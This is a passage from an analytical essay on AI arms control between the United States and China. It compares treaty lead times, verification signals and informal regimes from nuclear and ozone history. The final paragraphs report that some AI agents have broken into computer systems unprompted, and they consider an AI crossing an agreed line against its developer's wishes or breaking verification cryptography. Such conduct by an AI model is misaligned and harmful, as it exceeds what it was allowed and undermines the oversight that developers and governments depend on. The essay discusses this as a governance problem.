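McNamara favours careful borrowing, and proposes adapting to AI both Osgood's scheme of graduated, reciprocated steps and the Cold War idea of strategic stability, in which rivals jointly manage an arms race to make it less dangerous. McNamara also cites Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, who argued in 2019 that nuclear history holds lessons for military AI, including that small groups of experts can help bring about arms control.

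The critics' argument weakens signals that depend on physical things, such as counts of launchers or tests of inspection methods. It matters much less for reversals, matching drafts and mandates, which concern how governments bargain. American and Soviet negotiators used identical drafts for subjects as different as germ weapons and the seabed, and there is no obvious reason why such drafts should mean less for AI.

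### Treaties take years, AI changes in months

Past lead times probably transfer least well to AI. Among the six agreements examined from the start, the median time from the opening of formal talks to signature was about three years, and the range was six months to almost thirteen years.

At the UN scientific panel's estimate of one doubling every four to seven months, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle would grow in three years by between

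$$2^{36/7} \approx 35 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{36/4} = 512$$

times. Negotiators who set a limit by what models could do when talks opened would be signing a rule about obsolete systems. The test ban experts of 1958 needed only a few months and one new set of explosions to lose their agreed facts, and the physics of explosions was not changing.

Governments moved much faster on the hotline memorandum, the nuclear accident conventions and the matched nuclear cuts of 1991. In each case they either had a text to start from or promised only steps they could take immediately on their own. An AI agreement reached within a year or two will probably resemble these, with a narrow subject and few demands.

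An agreement on AI may not take the form of a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms control agreement has little bearing on whether it works. Informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments limit exports of certain missiles, have had some success. A forecaster who watches only for a signed, binding treaty could therefore miss the more likely outcome, an informal arrangement. It would make sense to estimate separately the chance of limits that both governments announce and observe without a treaty.

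Lead times from earlier treaties can still provide rough deadlines. For a binding agreement by December 2031, governments would need a negotiating mandate by the first half of 2029 if it took as long to produce a treaty as the mandates of 1985 and 1995 did. Trial inspections would have to begin by about January 2028 to match the lead time of the American chemical plant rehearsal. If those dates pass without a mandate or trial inspections, the estimated chance of an agreement by then should fall, unless an accident or a change of leader has given governments a reason to hurry.

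### Signals that AI lacks, and events without a precedent

Several of the most useful signals in earlier cases have no good counterpart in AI. Analysts could project the growth of the Soviet missile force, but they cannot project the gap between rival AI models.

Outsiders could also detect nuclear accidents and tests from a distance. No instrument outside a country's borders can detect a large training run, so other governments might learn of a violation only from an informer, a spy or the finished model.

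The search for substitutes was also a visible economic signal during the ozone talks. When DuPont restarted its research on substitutes in 1986, observers could infer that the company expected limits and thought it could adapt to them. Frontier AI models have no such substitute, because any product that could do the same work would itself be a frontier model. The nearest equivalent might be a leading developer shifting most of its spending from training stronger models to applying existing ones, but it could do that for commercial reasons alone.

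Other recent developments have no close precedent. On 2 December, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. American physicists' 1940 agreement to withhold papers on nuclear fission is a partial parallel, but the physicists were not selling a product built on the same research or making such discoveries as a by-product of testing it.

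AI companies can now discover something that affects every government's security and choose which government to tell first. Forecasters could therefore see Washington's position change suddenly because of a discovery that outsiders, including Beijing, know nothing about. A frightening discovery might make limits attractive, while a useful one might make the American lead seem worth protecting.

The discoveries may also affect verification, because the method for locating chips and the proposed monitoring of data centre cables both use cryptography. The first relies on a secret key and the second on hashes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries affect either method. Engineers designing checks for an AI agreement will have to assume that a future model might break them.

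Unlike missiles and CFCs, AI agents can act on their own, and some have already broken into computer systems without anyone telling them to. Arms control treaties generally assume that a government is behind any violation and that the other side can accuse or punish it. If an AI system crossed an agreed line against its developer's wishes, the two governments would need to establish what happened before deciding whether anyone had cheated. A working incident channel would then matter more than its low weight as a forecasting signal suggests.
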